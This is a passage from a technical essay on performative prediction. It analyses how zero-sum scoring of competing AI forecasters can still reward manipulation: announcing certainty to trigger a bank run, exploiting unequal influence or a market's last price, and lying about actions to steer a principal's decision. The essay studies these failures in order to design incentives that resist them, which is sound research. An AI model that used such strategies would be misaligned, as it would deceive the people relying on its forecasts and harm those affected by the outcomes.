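If f is curved, the average of its values at two reports usually differs from its value at the average report. In the bank run, reports of 0.10 and 0.85 have an average of 0.475. If depositors read that average, a run happens with probability 0.445. If a coin toss decides which report they read, the probability is 0.100 after the lower report and 0.864 after the higher one, or 0.482 on average. The difference is less than 4 points, but it changes which report the quadratic score favours, because the score switches from the lower report to the higher one at 0.475, halfway between them.

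The two designs give nearly the same result when forecasters disagree only slightly. If they report 0.10 and 0.20, the probability of a run is 0.125 when the principal publishes the average and 0.129 when a coin toss decides which report to publish.

### The bank run under a coin toss

Suppose both predictors agree on a fixed point p* and one of them switches to p′. Under averaging, a switch paid when it moved the event's probability more than halfway to the new report. Putting q̄ into the same test gives the expected payment for the switch under the quadratic score:

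(p′ − p*)·(f(p′) − p′).

This is positive exactly when f(p′) lies beyond p′ on the side away from p*. For example, a predictor that switches to a higher probability gains if publishing its report would make the event even more likely than reported.

When two newspaper AIs agreed that the probability of a run was 0.10 and the newspaper printed their average, neither could gain by changing its prediction. If the newspaper instead tosses a coin to decide which prediction to print, either AI can gain in expectation. Suppose one switches to 0.85. If the newspaper prints 0.85, the probability of a run becomes 0.864, so the AI that switched is off by 0.014 and its rival by 0.764, and the switch raises its score by 0.5836. If the newspaper prints 0.10, depositors stay calm and the switch lowers its score by 0.5625. The expected gain is half the difference, about 0.0105.

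A move to 0.85 is not even the best one available. The table gives the most profitable switch from each of the three correct forecasts:

| Agreed forecast | Best switch | Probability of a run if readers see the new report | Payment if they see the new report | Payment if they see the old one | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.802 | +0.492 | −0.462 | +0.0150 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.190 | +0.166 | −0.130 | +0.0180 |
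| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.208 | +0.476 | −0.410 | +0.0334 |

None of the three agreements is an equilibrium. The logarithmic score doesn't rescue any of them either.

Averaging protected the calm forecast because one AI alone could not raise the average past the tipping point at 0.6. With a coin toss, depositors see the new report itself half the time, so an AI that wants to cross the tipping point only has to report a number on the other side of it. This gives an AI a reason to depart from any correct forecast, wherever the tipping point lies between the other two correct forecasts.

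In this example no pair of definite reports is an equilibrium, so the AIs have to randomise. In one equilibrium, each AI reports about 0.14 with probability 0.86 and about 0.77 with probability 0.14. The AIs know that both reports are wrong by about 2 percentage points, since publishing 0.14 leads to a run with probability 0.12 and publishing 0.77 leads to one with probability 0.79. The bank has about a 21% chance of a run, compared with 10% when the newspaper prints the average and both AIs settle on the calm forecast.

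The average gains in the table are small compared with how much the score varies from one event to the next. An AI that switches from 0.1 to 0.78 wins about 0.76 if the bank has a run and loses about 0.60 if it does not, and the two outcomes are nearly equally likely. It would need about 8,000 such events before its average gain was two standard errors above zero. A predictor that learned only by trial and error might therefore never learn to switch, and a human forecaster who disliked risk might choose not to. But a predictor that knows f and maximises its expected score would still switch, and this is the kind of predictor that the score difference is meant to restrain.

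### Which agreed forecasts can fail?

The bank run has an unusual shape, but a theorem by Hudson shows that the weakness extends to nearly every forecast. For any zero-sum score of this kind, any number of predictors, and any agreed prediction other than equal probabilities for all outcomes, some continuous influence function makes that prediction a fixed point but not an equilibrium. The principal therefore can't tell whether an agreed forecast is safe by looking at the forecast alone, though random publication may still work for some influence functions.

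It covers a lottery that the principal draws either before or after the predictors report. If the principal draws early but keeps the result secret, the predictors face the same choice as with a later draw. If the chosen predictor learns that it was selected, its influence is no longer a matter of chance. In the bank run, it could then move from 0.1 to 0.85 and gain the 0.5836 without risking the loss of 0.5625. Secrecy is therefore necessary for equal exposure, although the bank run shows that it isn't sufficient.

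The exception for equal probabilities looks as if it might offer some safety. With two outcomes, it would mean that an agreed forecast of 50% is always an equilibrium. That is easy to test. Let f equal 0.5 for every forecast up to 0.5, rise in a straight line to 1 at a forecast of 0.51, and stay there. This function is continuous, and 0.5 is a fixed point. Now let one of two predictors switch from 0.50 to 0.51:

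- If readers see 0.51, the event is certain. The penalties are 0.2401 for the predictor that switched and 0.2500 for its rival, a gain of 0.0099.
- If readers see 0.50, the event remains a toss-up, and the one-point error costs 0.0001.

The expected gain is 0.0049, so agreement on 50% is not an equilibrium here, and equal probabilities are no safer than any other forecast. The same construction works with more outcomes if a slight lean towards one outcome makes that outcome certain. With this f, one predictor would gain by switching even in a group of 99, and a steeper rise in f gives the same result for larger groups. The exception is therefore at most a case that a particular proof leaves out, not a property of random publication.

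A jump from a toss-up to certainty over one percentage point is extreme, but institutions that act on thresholds can cause jumps nearly as steep. If a lender withdraws credit from every firm whose forecast default risk is above one half, for example, f would climb steeply around one half.

Random selection works better in a different design, where predictors describe the consequences of several actions and the principal decides what to do by believing one predictor chosen at random. Hudson proves that every equilibrium in this design leads to the best action.

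### Which influence functions are safe?

The payment formula for a switch gives an exact condition for two predictors, two outcomes and the quadratic score. An agreed fixed point p* is an equilibrium under a coin toss if and only if

f(p′) ≤ p′ for every p′ above p*, and f(p′) ≥ p′ for every p′ below it.

A forecast that is too high may raise the event's probability, but not above the forecast, and a forecast that is too low must not push the probability below the forecast.

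A continuous f with only one fixed point, p*, always meets this condition. The event's probability can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Since it equals the forecast only at p*, it must be higher than the forecast when the forecast is below p*, and lower when the forecast is above p*. So the coin toss is safe whenever there is only one correct forecast, however curved f is. The function that broke the agreement on 50% doesn't contradict this, because it has another fixed point at 1.

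The condition also shows that, judged by which honest agreements are stable, publishing one prediction at random is never better than averaging in this setting and is sometimes worse. If a predictor gains by switching under averaging, the event's probability must overshoot the published average. Under random publication, a predictor could then report that average and gain too. Any honest agreement that is stable under random publication is therefore stable under averaging, but the calm forecast in the bank run shows that the reverse is false.

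A steep response alone does not give predictors a reason to abandon a correct forecast if raising the forecast leads readers to make the outcome less likely. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%. Suppose the hospital instead raises such a patient's chance of receiving the care steadily, from zero at a forecast of 69% to certainty at 71%. The risk of death then falls by 35 points for each point added to the forecast, but only one forecast is correct, about 69.6%. Two predictors that both report it have no reason to change their reports, whether the hospital acts on their average or on one report at random. This is still bad for the patients, since about 70% of them die when care for everyone would reduce that to 20%.

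Adding a third predictor relaxes the condition. Each report now has a one-in-three chance of publication, so switching to a new report helps a predictor only if publishing it would move the event's probability more than one and a half times as far from p* as the report is. In general, this factor is half the number of predictors. No report in the bank run has that much effect, so all three correct forecasts are equilibria again, as they were under averaging. An AI that switched alone from 0.1 to 0.85 would now lose 0.180 on average, but two AIs that switched together would still gain about 0.10 each at the expense of the third.

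With three or more outcomes, a single fixed point is no longer enough, because the outcome's distribution can spiral outwards around it. Limiting the strength of the influence is still enough for two predictors under the quadratic score. If changing the forecast never moves the distribution of outcomes farther than the forecast itself moved, in straight-line distance, neither predictor gains by switching away from a fixed point they agree on. With two outcomes, this condition means a slope between −1 and 1.

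The same limit is too high for the logarithmic score when the agreed forecast is close to 0 or 1. Suppose f is linear with a slope of 0.6 and its fixed point is 1%. If one of two predictors switches to 50%, the event's average probability rises to 15.7%. Under the logarithmic score, a report of 50% beats a report of 1% whenever the event's probability exceeds 14.9%, because the score heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. The predictor who switches therefore expects to outscore the other, and because f is linear, the same is true when the principal publishes the average. Under this score, no positive slope limit is low enough for every fixed point, so a principal who uses it must also know that the correct forecast isn't too close to 0 or 1.

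A principal who prefers the coin toss to the average should therefore use the quadratic score and check whether a different forecast could also have proved correct. For many events it could not, and the coin toss is safe. If it could, as with a bank run, the principal should publish the average or add a third predictor.

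## What goes wrong when one prediction has more influence than the other?

Depositors who see two forecasts side by side in a newspaper may take one more seriously because that AI has a better-known name or a better record. If the newspaper prints only the average, readers can't choose their own weights, because they never see the separate forecasts. If they see both forecasts, or only one, one predictor may have much more influence than the other, and the score difference can then reward manipulation even when only one forecast would be correct.

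Suppose readers respond to w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two predictors' weights and add up to one. Averaging is the case where both weights are one half.

### The payment with unequal weights

Take a linear influence function with slope a, and let d₁ and d₂ again be the distances of the two reports from the fixed point. The event's probability is then a(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) away from the fixed point. Putting this into the difference of quadratic scores gives

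E[R₁] = (1 − 2a·w₂)d₂² − (1 − 2a·w₁)d₁² + 2a(w₂ − w₁)d₁d₂.

The term with d₂² is what predictor 1 gains from its rival's error. It would be d₂² if forecasts had no influence, but with a positive slope the rival's report pulls the event towards itself, so the rival loses less for the same error. The term with d₁² is what predictor 1 loses from its own error, which its own influence reduces in the same way. The remaining term depends on both errors, and if the slope isn't zero, it vanishes only when the weights are equal. Under averaging, predictor 1 could therefore ignore its rival's forecast when choosing its own.

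With unequal weights it can't. As long as 1 − 2a·w₁ is positive, predictor 1's best report is at

d₁ = −a(w₁ − w₂)d₂ / (1 − 2a·w₁).

If predictor 1 has more weight than its rival, it does best by erring on the opposite side of the fixed point from the rival, because it can pull the event away from the rival's report. If it has less weight, it does best by erring on the same side as the rival, because the rival's report pulls the event that way.

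The size of these reactions depends on the slope. Suppose predictor 1 has 60% of the weight, the fixed point is 0.6, and the rival mistakenly reports 0.7. At a slope of 0.4, predictor 1's best report is about 0.585. At a slope of 0.8, it is 0.2. The event then has probability 0.44, so predictor 1 is off by 24 percentage points and its rival by 26. Predictor 1 expects to gain 0.0100, compared with 0.0036 if it had reported the fixed point, 0.6.

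The fixed point is still an equilibrium in that example, but predictors that learn by responding to each other may never reach it. The rival's best reply to 0.2 is about 0.42, and predictor 1's best reply to that is to announce certainty. At a slope of 0.8, alternating best replies converge to the fixed point only if neither weight exceeds about 0.59.

### How much inequality the score can tolerate

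If the rival reports the fixed point, d₂ is zero and predictor 1's expected score is −(1 − 2a·w₁)d₁². Predictor 1 loses by leaving the fixed point if a·w₁ is below one half and gains if a·w₁ is above it. The product a·w₁ is how far the event's probability moves for each point of change in predictor 1's report, so this is the halfway test again. The fixed point is an equilibrium if neither predictor's product exceeds one half.

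| Influence slope | Largest weight one predictor can have |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

When the slope is at most one half, an honest agreement can hold even if one predictor has all the influence. In the linear example, where the slope was 0.4, a predictor that alone affected the event lost 0.008 by moving its prediction from 0.6 to 0.8.

The limit is the same for any number of rivals if they all report the fixed point. In the market with one trader holding half the capital and fifty holding 1% each, the large trader reported 0.637 when each trader kept its own score. Under the score difference, it is an equilibrium for all 51 traders to report 0.6, and this would still be an equilibrium at any slope up to 1.

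The bank run example tolerates much less inequality in influence. With equal weights, two AIs that agreed on a 10% chance of a run had no reason to change their forecasts. If depositors instead give one AI 52% of the weight and it predicts a run with certainty, they respond to a combined forecast of 0.568, and a run has probability 0.561. This is just past halfway from 0.1 to 1, so the AI gains 0.019. With 51% of the weight, it would have lost 0.001. The agreement on 10% is therefore stable only if depositors give the two AIs almost equal weight, which no newspaper could guarantee.

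A third AI helps here too. If none of the three has more than 40% of the weight and all three agree on any one of the three correct forecasts, none can gain by changing its own forecast.

### One published report and one hidden report

Suppose the newspaper publishes one AI's forecast and keeps the other's hidden until the outcome is known. The AIs report at the same time, and both know whose forecast will appear. The published AI has a weight of 1 and the hidden AI a weight of 0. Let the slope be 0.8 and the fixed point 0.5.

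If both AIs report 0.5, the event has a probability of 0.5 and neither AI expects to gain. If the published AI announces 1 instead, the probability rises to 0.9. The published AI's expected penalty is then 0.10 and the hidden AI's is 0.25, so the published AI expects to gain 0.15 by switching. It can expect the same gain from announcing 0, which makes the event unlikely.

The published AI can't announce 1 every time, because the hidden AI would learn to report 0.9 and the published AI would lose 0.01. So the published AI announces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden AI can't predict whether the event's probability will be 0.1 or 0.9, so its best report is 0.5. If it reported 0.6 instead, its average loss would rise from 0.15 to 0.16.

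A lone predictor facing the same influence function would also gain 0.15 by announcing certainty, since its expected penalty would fall from 0.25 to 0.10. Competition doesn't reduce this gain, because the hidden AI's report of 0.5 acts like a fixed 50% benchmark.

The term that rewards predictability, G(q), still cancels here, leaving only the difference between the two errors. The hidden AI's prediction is off from the event's probability by 40 points, which adds 0.16 to the published AI's score, and the published AI's own prediction is off by 10 points, which subtracts 0.01. The published AI gains by moving the event's probability away from the hidden AI's report, which in this case also happens to make the event more predictable.

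The match with the lone predictor is exact only because the fixed point is 0.5. With a fixed point of 0.6, the published AI gains 0.1496 in equilibrium, compared with 0.16 for a lone manipulator.

Hudson's lemma that both predictors score zero in every equilibrium does not apply here. Its proof assumes that a predictor can copy its rival's forecast, and the hidden AI can't copy a forecast that its rival picks by a private coin toss. Randomising its forecast gave neither AI an advantage when a coin toss decided which forecast to publish, because both AIs then had the same options.

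The two AIs' records would mislead a principal who checked them, because the published AI, which manipulates outcomes, looks like a much better forecaster on quadratic scores. Its confident forecasts come true nine times in ten, while the hidden AI forecasts 50% for events that happen half the time.

Less extreme weights give smaller gains, but the effect on the event does not shrink to match. With the same slope and fixed point, the equilibria are as follows:

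| Weight of the more influential report | What it says | Event's probability | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0 or 1 | 0.24 or 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0 or 1 | 0.18 or 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.15 |

Just above the limit, the more influential predictor jumps from honestly reporting 0.5 to reporting certainty, even though it gains almost nothing. This changes the event's probability by 25 percentage points. A principal therefore can't assume that a small excess of influence does little harm.

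In the bank run, the published AI can gain far more. If the hidden AI reports 0.1 and the published AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run is 0.946 and the published AI gains 0.713. When the newspaper printed the average, the same move lost 0.021.

A hidden AI that expected this would raise its report from 0.1 to about 0.51 in equilibrium. The published AI reports a probability of 1 about half the time and about 0.03 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.184. The bank then has a 51% chance of a run, compared with 10% in the calm equilibrium under averaging and about 21% in the random-publication equilibrium.

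### The last price in a market

Prediction markets can give one report all the influence without anyone intending it. One example is a subsidised market that pays each trader its own score minus the previous report's. Hanson (2007) calls this a *market scoring rule* in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. He points out that a trader can always avoid a loss by repeating the previous report, and expects the highest profit by reporting what it believes. This argument takes the trader's belief about the event as given, so it doesn't cover a trader whose report changes the event.

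If depositors read the closing price, the last report has a weight of 1, and the trader who makes it has already seen the report it will be scored against. This is worse than the game with a hidden rival, because the last trader doesn't need to randomise. If the price is 0.1, the trader can move it to 1, make a run probable and expect a score of 0.713.

Whatever the earlier price was, the last trader in the bank run can expect at least 0.184. In the linear case with slope 0.8 and fixed point 0.5, the last trader can expect at least 0.15. Every trader who understands this wants to trade last.

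Honest traders can lose heavily. Suppose one of them moves the price from 0.3 to 0.1, believing correctly that the bank is safe at that price. The trader would expect to earn 0.04 if the price stayed there, but expects to lose 0.298 if the last trader then moves it to 1. A trader who foresaw this would have left the price at 0.3, even though the correction was right when it was made.

Later trades are the usual defence against manipulation. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models how prices move after someone manipulates them. In that model, other traders partly reverse the change because they think the new price is wrong, but some of the effect can last. Markets are harder to manipulate when they have more traders or when people learn less from the price.

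This defence does little against a final trade, which nobody has time to reverse. It is also weaker whenever the price affects the event. The model's self-correction starts from a price that has moved away from the true probability, but here the depositors' reaction moves that probability most of the way to the price. Once they have seen a price of 1 and reacted, a run has a 94.6% chance, so a trader looking for mistakes finds an error of only about 5 points.

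*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises the concern that a rich trader has a reason to distort prices in election markets if those prices affect what voters believe. The study uses an agent-based model, in which simulated traders follow simple rules, to examine how a large biased trader can shift prices when the others partly follow the market. It also notes that much of the early evidence on such markets came from platforms such as the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which limited each trader's exposure to a few thousand dollars.

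Position limits can reduce the last-price problem if they restrict how far one trader can move the price. In the linear case, a last trader who moves the price away from the fixed point gains 0.6 times the square of the move, so a limit of 10 points cuts the gain from 0.15 to 0.006. The gain is still positive, and a trader could repeat it in many markets. In the bank run, a limit of 5 points would eliminate the gain from moving the price away from 0.1, because the influence slope near that forecast is below one half. However, limits also slow down traders with good information.

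Some traders can influence the outcome directly, without going through the price. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, model two players who trade in turn under a market scoring rule and then take public actions, called votes, that determine what their trades pay. One example is a member of Congress who could trade on a bill and then vote on it. Equalising the weights on the reports would not remove this influence, because the member's vote affects the outcome even if nobody reads the market.

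### Showing the influential report to the rival

The published AI gained because its rival had to report before knowing what the public would read. The principal can prevent this by having the published AI report first. The rival then sees that report and makes its own forecast, which stays hidden until the outcome is known.

When the rival's turn comes, the published report p₁ is fixed, and so is the event's probability, f(p₁). The rival has no influence, so it faces an ordinary strictly proper score and reports exactly f(p₁). Its own error is then zero. The published AI expects the rival's loss from error minus its own, which leaves

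E[R₁] = −D(f(p₁), p₁).

Under the quadratic score this is −(f(p₁) − p₁)². Only its own inaccuracy lowers the published AI's score, so it does best by publishing a fixed point. With slope 0.8 and fixed point 0.5, announcing certainty now lowers its score by 0.01. Changing the event's probability no longer makes the rival's prediction less accurate, because the rival has already taken the change into account.

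Boeken and colleagues needed two independent results to give a single forecaster this incentive, but one is enough here because the rival's score measures how uncertain the event was after publication.

The order of reports makes a large difference in both examples:

| When the influential AI reports | Its expected payment, slope 0.8 and fixed point 0.5 | Its expected payment, bank run | Chance of a run |
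|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the rival say 0.5, or 0.1 in the bank run | 0.15 | 0.713 | 95% |
| At the same time as the rival | 0.15 | 0.184 | 51% |
| Before the rival, which sees the report | 0 | 0 | 10%, 60% or 90% |

Hudson proves the general result for any number of predictors. One predictor reports first, the others see its prediction before answering, and their answers stay hidden. If a fixed point exists, all the predictors report the same fixed point in every equilibrium. The theorem holds for any influence slope and doesn't require a unique fixed point, so it covers cases where averaging and random publication both fail.

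The rival's report doesn't have to be perfectly secret. Suppose readers give it a weight of w₂. In the linear case, once the rival has made its best reply, the published AI expects

−(1 − a)²d₁² / (1 − 2a·w₂).

This is highest at the fixed point as long as a·w₂ is below one half. The weight limit from the simultaneous game therefore still applies to the last report, but no longer to the first. At a slope of 0.8, the rival could have up to 62.5% of the influence before the arrangement failed.

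Keeping a market scoring rule open longer isn't enough to make this repair. Suppose depositors read the price at noon and trading continues until evening. The noon trader still receives its score minus the score of the report *before* it, so the more accurate evening price doesn't affect its payment, and the trader still gains 0.713 by announcing a run. The principal would have to score the noon price against a later report instead. The noon trader could then expect zero at best, so it would need a fee to take part.

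The penalty for inaccuracy can also be very small. In the bank run example, the published AI's worst possible report is that the probability of a run is 0. A run then happens with probability 0.081, and the expected penalty is 0.0066. The penalty for reporting that a run is certain is 0.0029, which anyone who stood to profit from a panic would readily accept. The principal can increase these penalties by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, but to choose the constant it would need some idea of how much the published predictor might gain elsewhere.

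If no fixed point exists, the published predictor can't avoid a loss. In the epidemic example, where officials act only on forecasts above one half, the best published forecast is one half. Officials then do nothing, many people become infected, and the published predictor loses 0.25. Its rival could predict the infections with certainty, but the officials never saw its report.

### Which correct forecast?

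The sequential order makes predictors honest about what will happen, but it gives them no incentive to favor a good outcome. Under Hudson's theorem, if there are several fixed points, the first predictor chooses among them, and no predictor has an incentive to prefer one choice over another.

Averaging two AIs' forecasts favoured calm in the bank run, but only because of where the tipping point lay. The sequential order favours neither outcome, so the choice depends on whatever else affects the AI whose forecast is published, such as its training data or a slight, unintended preference. A preference too weak to matter under most scores could therefore decide whether the bank fails.

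A bad outcome can be a fixed point, as in a bank run, where each depositor who reads the forecast and protects their own savings makes the run more likely. Hudson mentions the hope that such fixed points will be rare because people who read a forecast of disaster will try to prevent it, but calls this "not a robust argument".

A principal who knows which outcome it wants can use the AI's indifference to get it. Suppose the newspaper adds 0.01 to the published AI's score whenever there is no run. Publishing 0.9 now scores 0.008 less than publishing 0.1, so the AI prefers the lower forecast. The bonus also distorts that forecast slightly. The best report becomes about 0.094, and the probability of a run is then about 0.098, so the error is less than half a percentage point.

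This works because "no run" is easy to define and clearly better. For a forecast with thousands of possible outcomes, the principal would have to write down its preferences over all of them. A score that treats outcomes alike was supposed to make that unnecessary. For a predictor that reports fixed points, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the more cautious approach of asking it only questions with a single fixed point that is also desirable. The principal would then need to know a lot about f before asking.

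## Does asking for predictions conditional on actions secure the symmetry?

The newspaper could ask each AI privately how likely a run would be after each headline it might print. In the bank run example, the correct answers include a 10% chance after a headline of 10% and a 90% chance after a headline of 90%. An editor who wants a true, harmless headline then prints the 10% one. The editor makes this choice, whereas the score for a single forecast did not favour calm over panic.

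In *action-conditional predictions*, each predictor states the probability of the outcome for every action the principal might take. Let q_a denote the true probability given action a. If the reports can affect the outcome only through the principal's action, q_a is the same whatever anyone reports. Boeken and colleagues require a condition to provide this separation. Once the principal has acted, no predictor can influence the outcome, so none has more influence than another. However, the reports still affect which action the principal takes, and a predictor may have reason to steer that choice.

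### How a lone predictor steers the choice

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) gives the standard example. A principal wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. A lone predictor knows these probabilities and receives the logarithmic score for its forecast of the outcome under whichever action the principal takes.

If the predictor is honest, the principal takes action 1, and the predictor's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If the predictor instead claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance of success, the principal takes action 2. The predictor described action 2 correctly, so its expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. The lie raises the predictor's expected score by 0.131 and halves the chance of a good outcome. The principal never tries action 1, so no outcome can show that the prediction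 about it was false.

Other symmetric scores have the same problem, because they also reward a correct forecast of 25% more than a correct forecast of 50%. Othman and Sandholm call a score *quasi-strictly proper* for a given way of choosing if the principal ends up with its preferred action and the predictor does strictly best by describing that action truthfully, with no incentive to lie about the others. They prove the more general result that no symmetric score for a single predictor has this property when the principal takes the action that looks best.

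In Hudson's intensive care example, extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%. Under the quadratic score, a correct forecast has an expected penalty of 0.09 if the hospital withholds the care and 0.16 if it provides it. A lone predictor therefore does best by claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90%, so that the hospital withholds it.

A principal with only one predictor has two options, the first of which is to randomise its choice of action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that strict incentives for honesty about every action require the principal to give every action some chance of being chosen. The principal can then divide each score by the probability of the action it took, so that rarely chosen actions count for more. In the example, disparaging action 1 would then lower the predictor's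 score by 0.223 on average. But the principal must sometimes take actions it believes are terrible. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this, and adds that in machine learning, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

The other option is to give up symmetry. With G(p) = p², a correct forecast earns 0.25 under action 1 and 0.0625 under action 2, so the predictor scores higher under the action that the principal prefers. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal can get an honest recommendation from a single expert exactly when a convex function can represent the principal's preferences, in a weak sense that they define. Expected value meets this condition. But the scoring rule then has to encode the principal's preferences, which are often hard to specify. Hudson also warns that rewarding an expert in proportion to the principal's utility can fail if the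 outcome changes the principal's preferences or its ability to report them.

### What a rival changes

Now suppose two predictors report on every action, and the principal pays each the score difference for the action taken. If the rival is honest about every action, a predictor's expected payment under action a is −D(q_a, p_a), where p_a is its own report for that action. This is at most zero whichever action the principal takes, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the choice.

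When the newspaper printed the average of two AIs' unconditional forecasts, one AI could gain by abandoning an agreed 90%, because this changed the probability of a run and made the rival's forecast wrong. If the rival has instead given an honest conditional forecast for every action, its forecasts can't be made wrong this way. Steering the principal towards a different action only changes which forecast counts, and that forecast is correct too.

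Honest reporting by both predictors is therefore an equilibrium under any decision rule the principal uses to choose an action from their reports, even if one predictor influences the choice far more than the other. There may also be dishonest equilibria, depending on the decision rule.

Hudson's main theorem concerns a principal who believes the most favourable report about each action and then takes the action that looks best. With two or more predictors, the principal takes its truly preferred action in every equilibrium, and every predictor describes that action correctly. The proof uses the earlier lemma that every equilibrium payment is zero. The lemma still holds here because a predictor can copy its rival's report on every action.

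For two predictors, the first step shows that no action can look better than the best action really is. If one did, the principal would take an action that at least one predictor had overstated. The predictor with the less favourable report on that action (either one, if they agree) could report the truth instead without changing the principal's choice, because the principal was relying on the other report. That predictor would then expect to outscore its rival, and so to score above zero, which contradicts the lemma.

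The second step shows that neither predictor understates the best action in equilibrium. If one did, the other could describe that action truthfully. No other action looks better, by the first step, so the principal would take the best action, using a fixed rule to settle ties. The truthful predictor would again expect a score above zero. Both predictors must therefore describe the best action correctly in equilibrium, and the principal takes it.

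In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose both predictors report a 20% chance for action 1, where the true chance is 50%, and correctly report 25% for action 2. The principal takes action 2, and both predictors score zero relative to each other. If predictor 2 changes its report on action 1 to 50%, the principal takes action 1. Predictor 2's expected log score is then −0.693 and its rival's is −0.916, so predictor 2 gains 0.223 in expected relative score.

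If each predictor kept its own score, predictor 2 would have no reason to correct the lie. Correcting it would lower predictor 2's score from −0.562 to −0.693, because action 1 is harder to predict. Two predictors could then leave the principal with the wrong action without communicating. When each predictor instead receives its own score minus the other's, predictor 2 gains by correcting the lie.

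### Each predictor must be able to expose the other

The correction raises a predictor's score only if it can change what the principal does. Suppose the principal listens only to predictor 1 and uses predictor 2 just for scoring. Predictor 1 understates the prospects of action 1, and both predictors describe action 2 correctly. The principal takes action 2, and both score zero. Even if predictor 2 reports the true 50% for action 1, it gains nothing, because the principal never acts on that report. Predictor 1 then can't gain by changing its reports either, because predictor 2 is right about both actions. This is an equilibrium in which the principal takes the wrong action even though every prediction it can check is perfect.

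Chen and colleagues give an example from a market in which the last trader has this kind of control. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance.

If this trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because it didn't improve the wind forecast. If it also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast. Chen and colleagues calculate an expected gain of 2/9, counting the squared error for both outcomes. With the single squared gap used in the earlier examples, the gain is 1/9. The payment is a difference between two scores, but this trader is the last to trade, so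 nobody can correct its lie about wind.

The table compares five ways the principal could combine reports in Othman and Sandholm's example. Predictor 1 claims 20% for action 1, its rival honestly reports 50%, and both report 25% for action 2. Payments use the logarithmic score.

| What the principal believes | Action taken | Rival's expected payment | What Hudson proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 only | 2 | 0 | no guarantee |
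| The more favourable report on each action | 1 | 0.223 | best action, for two or more predictors |
| The average report on each action | 1 | 0.223 | best action, for two predictors |
| One predictor, chosen at random | 1 or 2, equally likely | 0.112 | best action, for two or more predictors |
| The less favourable report on each action | 2 | 0 | no guarantee |

### Averaging the reports

A principal may not want to believe the more favourable report whenever predictors disagree. As Hudson points out, this discards half of the information provided, and a principal might not stick to it. Averaging uses every report, but the guarantee then requires the principal's preferences to satisfy the independence axiom. This means that if the principal prefers one distribution of outcomes to another, it must still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third distribution. Anyone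 who maximises expected utility satisfies this axiom. Without it, averaging could reverse the principal's choice between two actions by mixing the truth about each with the same false report.

When the principal averages the reports, a predictor may have to lie about one action to expose a rival's lie about another. Suppose a good outcome has an 80% chance under action 1 and a 60% chance under action 2, and predictor 1 reports 0% and 60%. If predictor 2 truthfully reports 80% and 60%, the averages are 40% and 60%, and the principal takes the wrong action. If predictor 2 instead reports 80% and 0%, the averages are 40% and 30%, so the principal takes action 1 and predictor 2 gains 0.64 under the quadratic score. Its false report about action 2 doesn't lower its score, because the principal doesn't take that action.

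With three predictors, this may not be enough. If the other two both report 0% for action 1 and 60% for action 2, the third can raise the average for action 1 to at most 33% and cannot lower the average for action 2 below 40%. The wrong action is therefore still chosen, and all three predictors score zero.

Even two predictors can fail if the principal doesn't ask about every action. Suppose the principal already knows that action 2 has a 60% chance of success and asks only about action 1. If one predictor reports 0%, the average can't exceed 50%, so the principal won't try action 1 whatever the other predictor reports. This doesn't contradict Hudson's theorem, which assumes that the predictors report on all the actions. But principals often know more about the status quo than about the alternatives, and a principal who averages reports should still judge the status quo by the predictors'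 reports.

### Choosing a predictor at random

When predictor 1 makes a falsely pessimistic prediction about action 1 and the principal picks one predictor at random to follow, the principal follows the rival half the time. It then takes action 1, and the rival gains 0.223. Otherwise the principal takes action 2, which both predictors have described correctly, and neither gains. The rival's expected gain is therefore 0.112, which is enough to rule out the lie in equilibrium.

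Random publication worked less well for unconditional forecasts. In the bank run example, an AI could gain by switching from 10% to 85%, because its rival's 10% was badly wrong whenever the newspaper printed the 85% forecast. Suppose the newspaper instead asks both AIs how likely a run would be after each possible headline, and uses a randomly chosen AI's answers to decide which one to print. An AI could still get the 85% headline printed by lying about its effects, but an honest rival would put the probability of a run after that headline at 86.4%, so the lie would earn a negative score.

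### Believing the less favourable report

A cautious principal might believe the most pessimistic prediction it hears about each action, but this allows one predictor to block a good action. Suppose the principal already knows that action 2 has a 25% chance of a good outcome and asks only about action 1. If predictor 1 claims 20%, the principal's estimate for action 1 can't exceed 20% whatever the other predictor reports, so the principal takes action 2.

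If the principal also asks about action 2, the rival can respond by claiming that action 2 has only a 19% chance. This makes action 1 look better again, and the rival gains 0.223 when the principal takes it. Predictor 1 can prevent this by reporting 0% for action 1. Under the quadratic score, that report remains an equilibrium if the principal takes action 2 whenever the two actions look equally bad. A rule meant to protect the principal from overly optimistic predictions therefore lets each predictor veto an action without losing anything.

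When the principal believes the more favourable report, exaggeration is easy to punish, because the principal acts on the exaggerated claim, the outcome tests it, and the rival predictor's score improves. But this protection holds only in equilibrium. If the predictors make mistakes, the principal may act on an exaggerated claim before any score can discourage it.

### Actions the principal doesn't take

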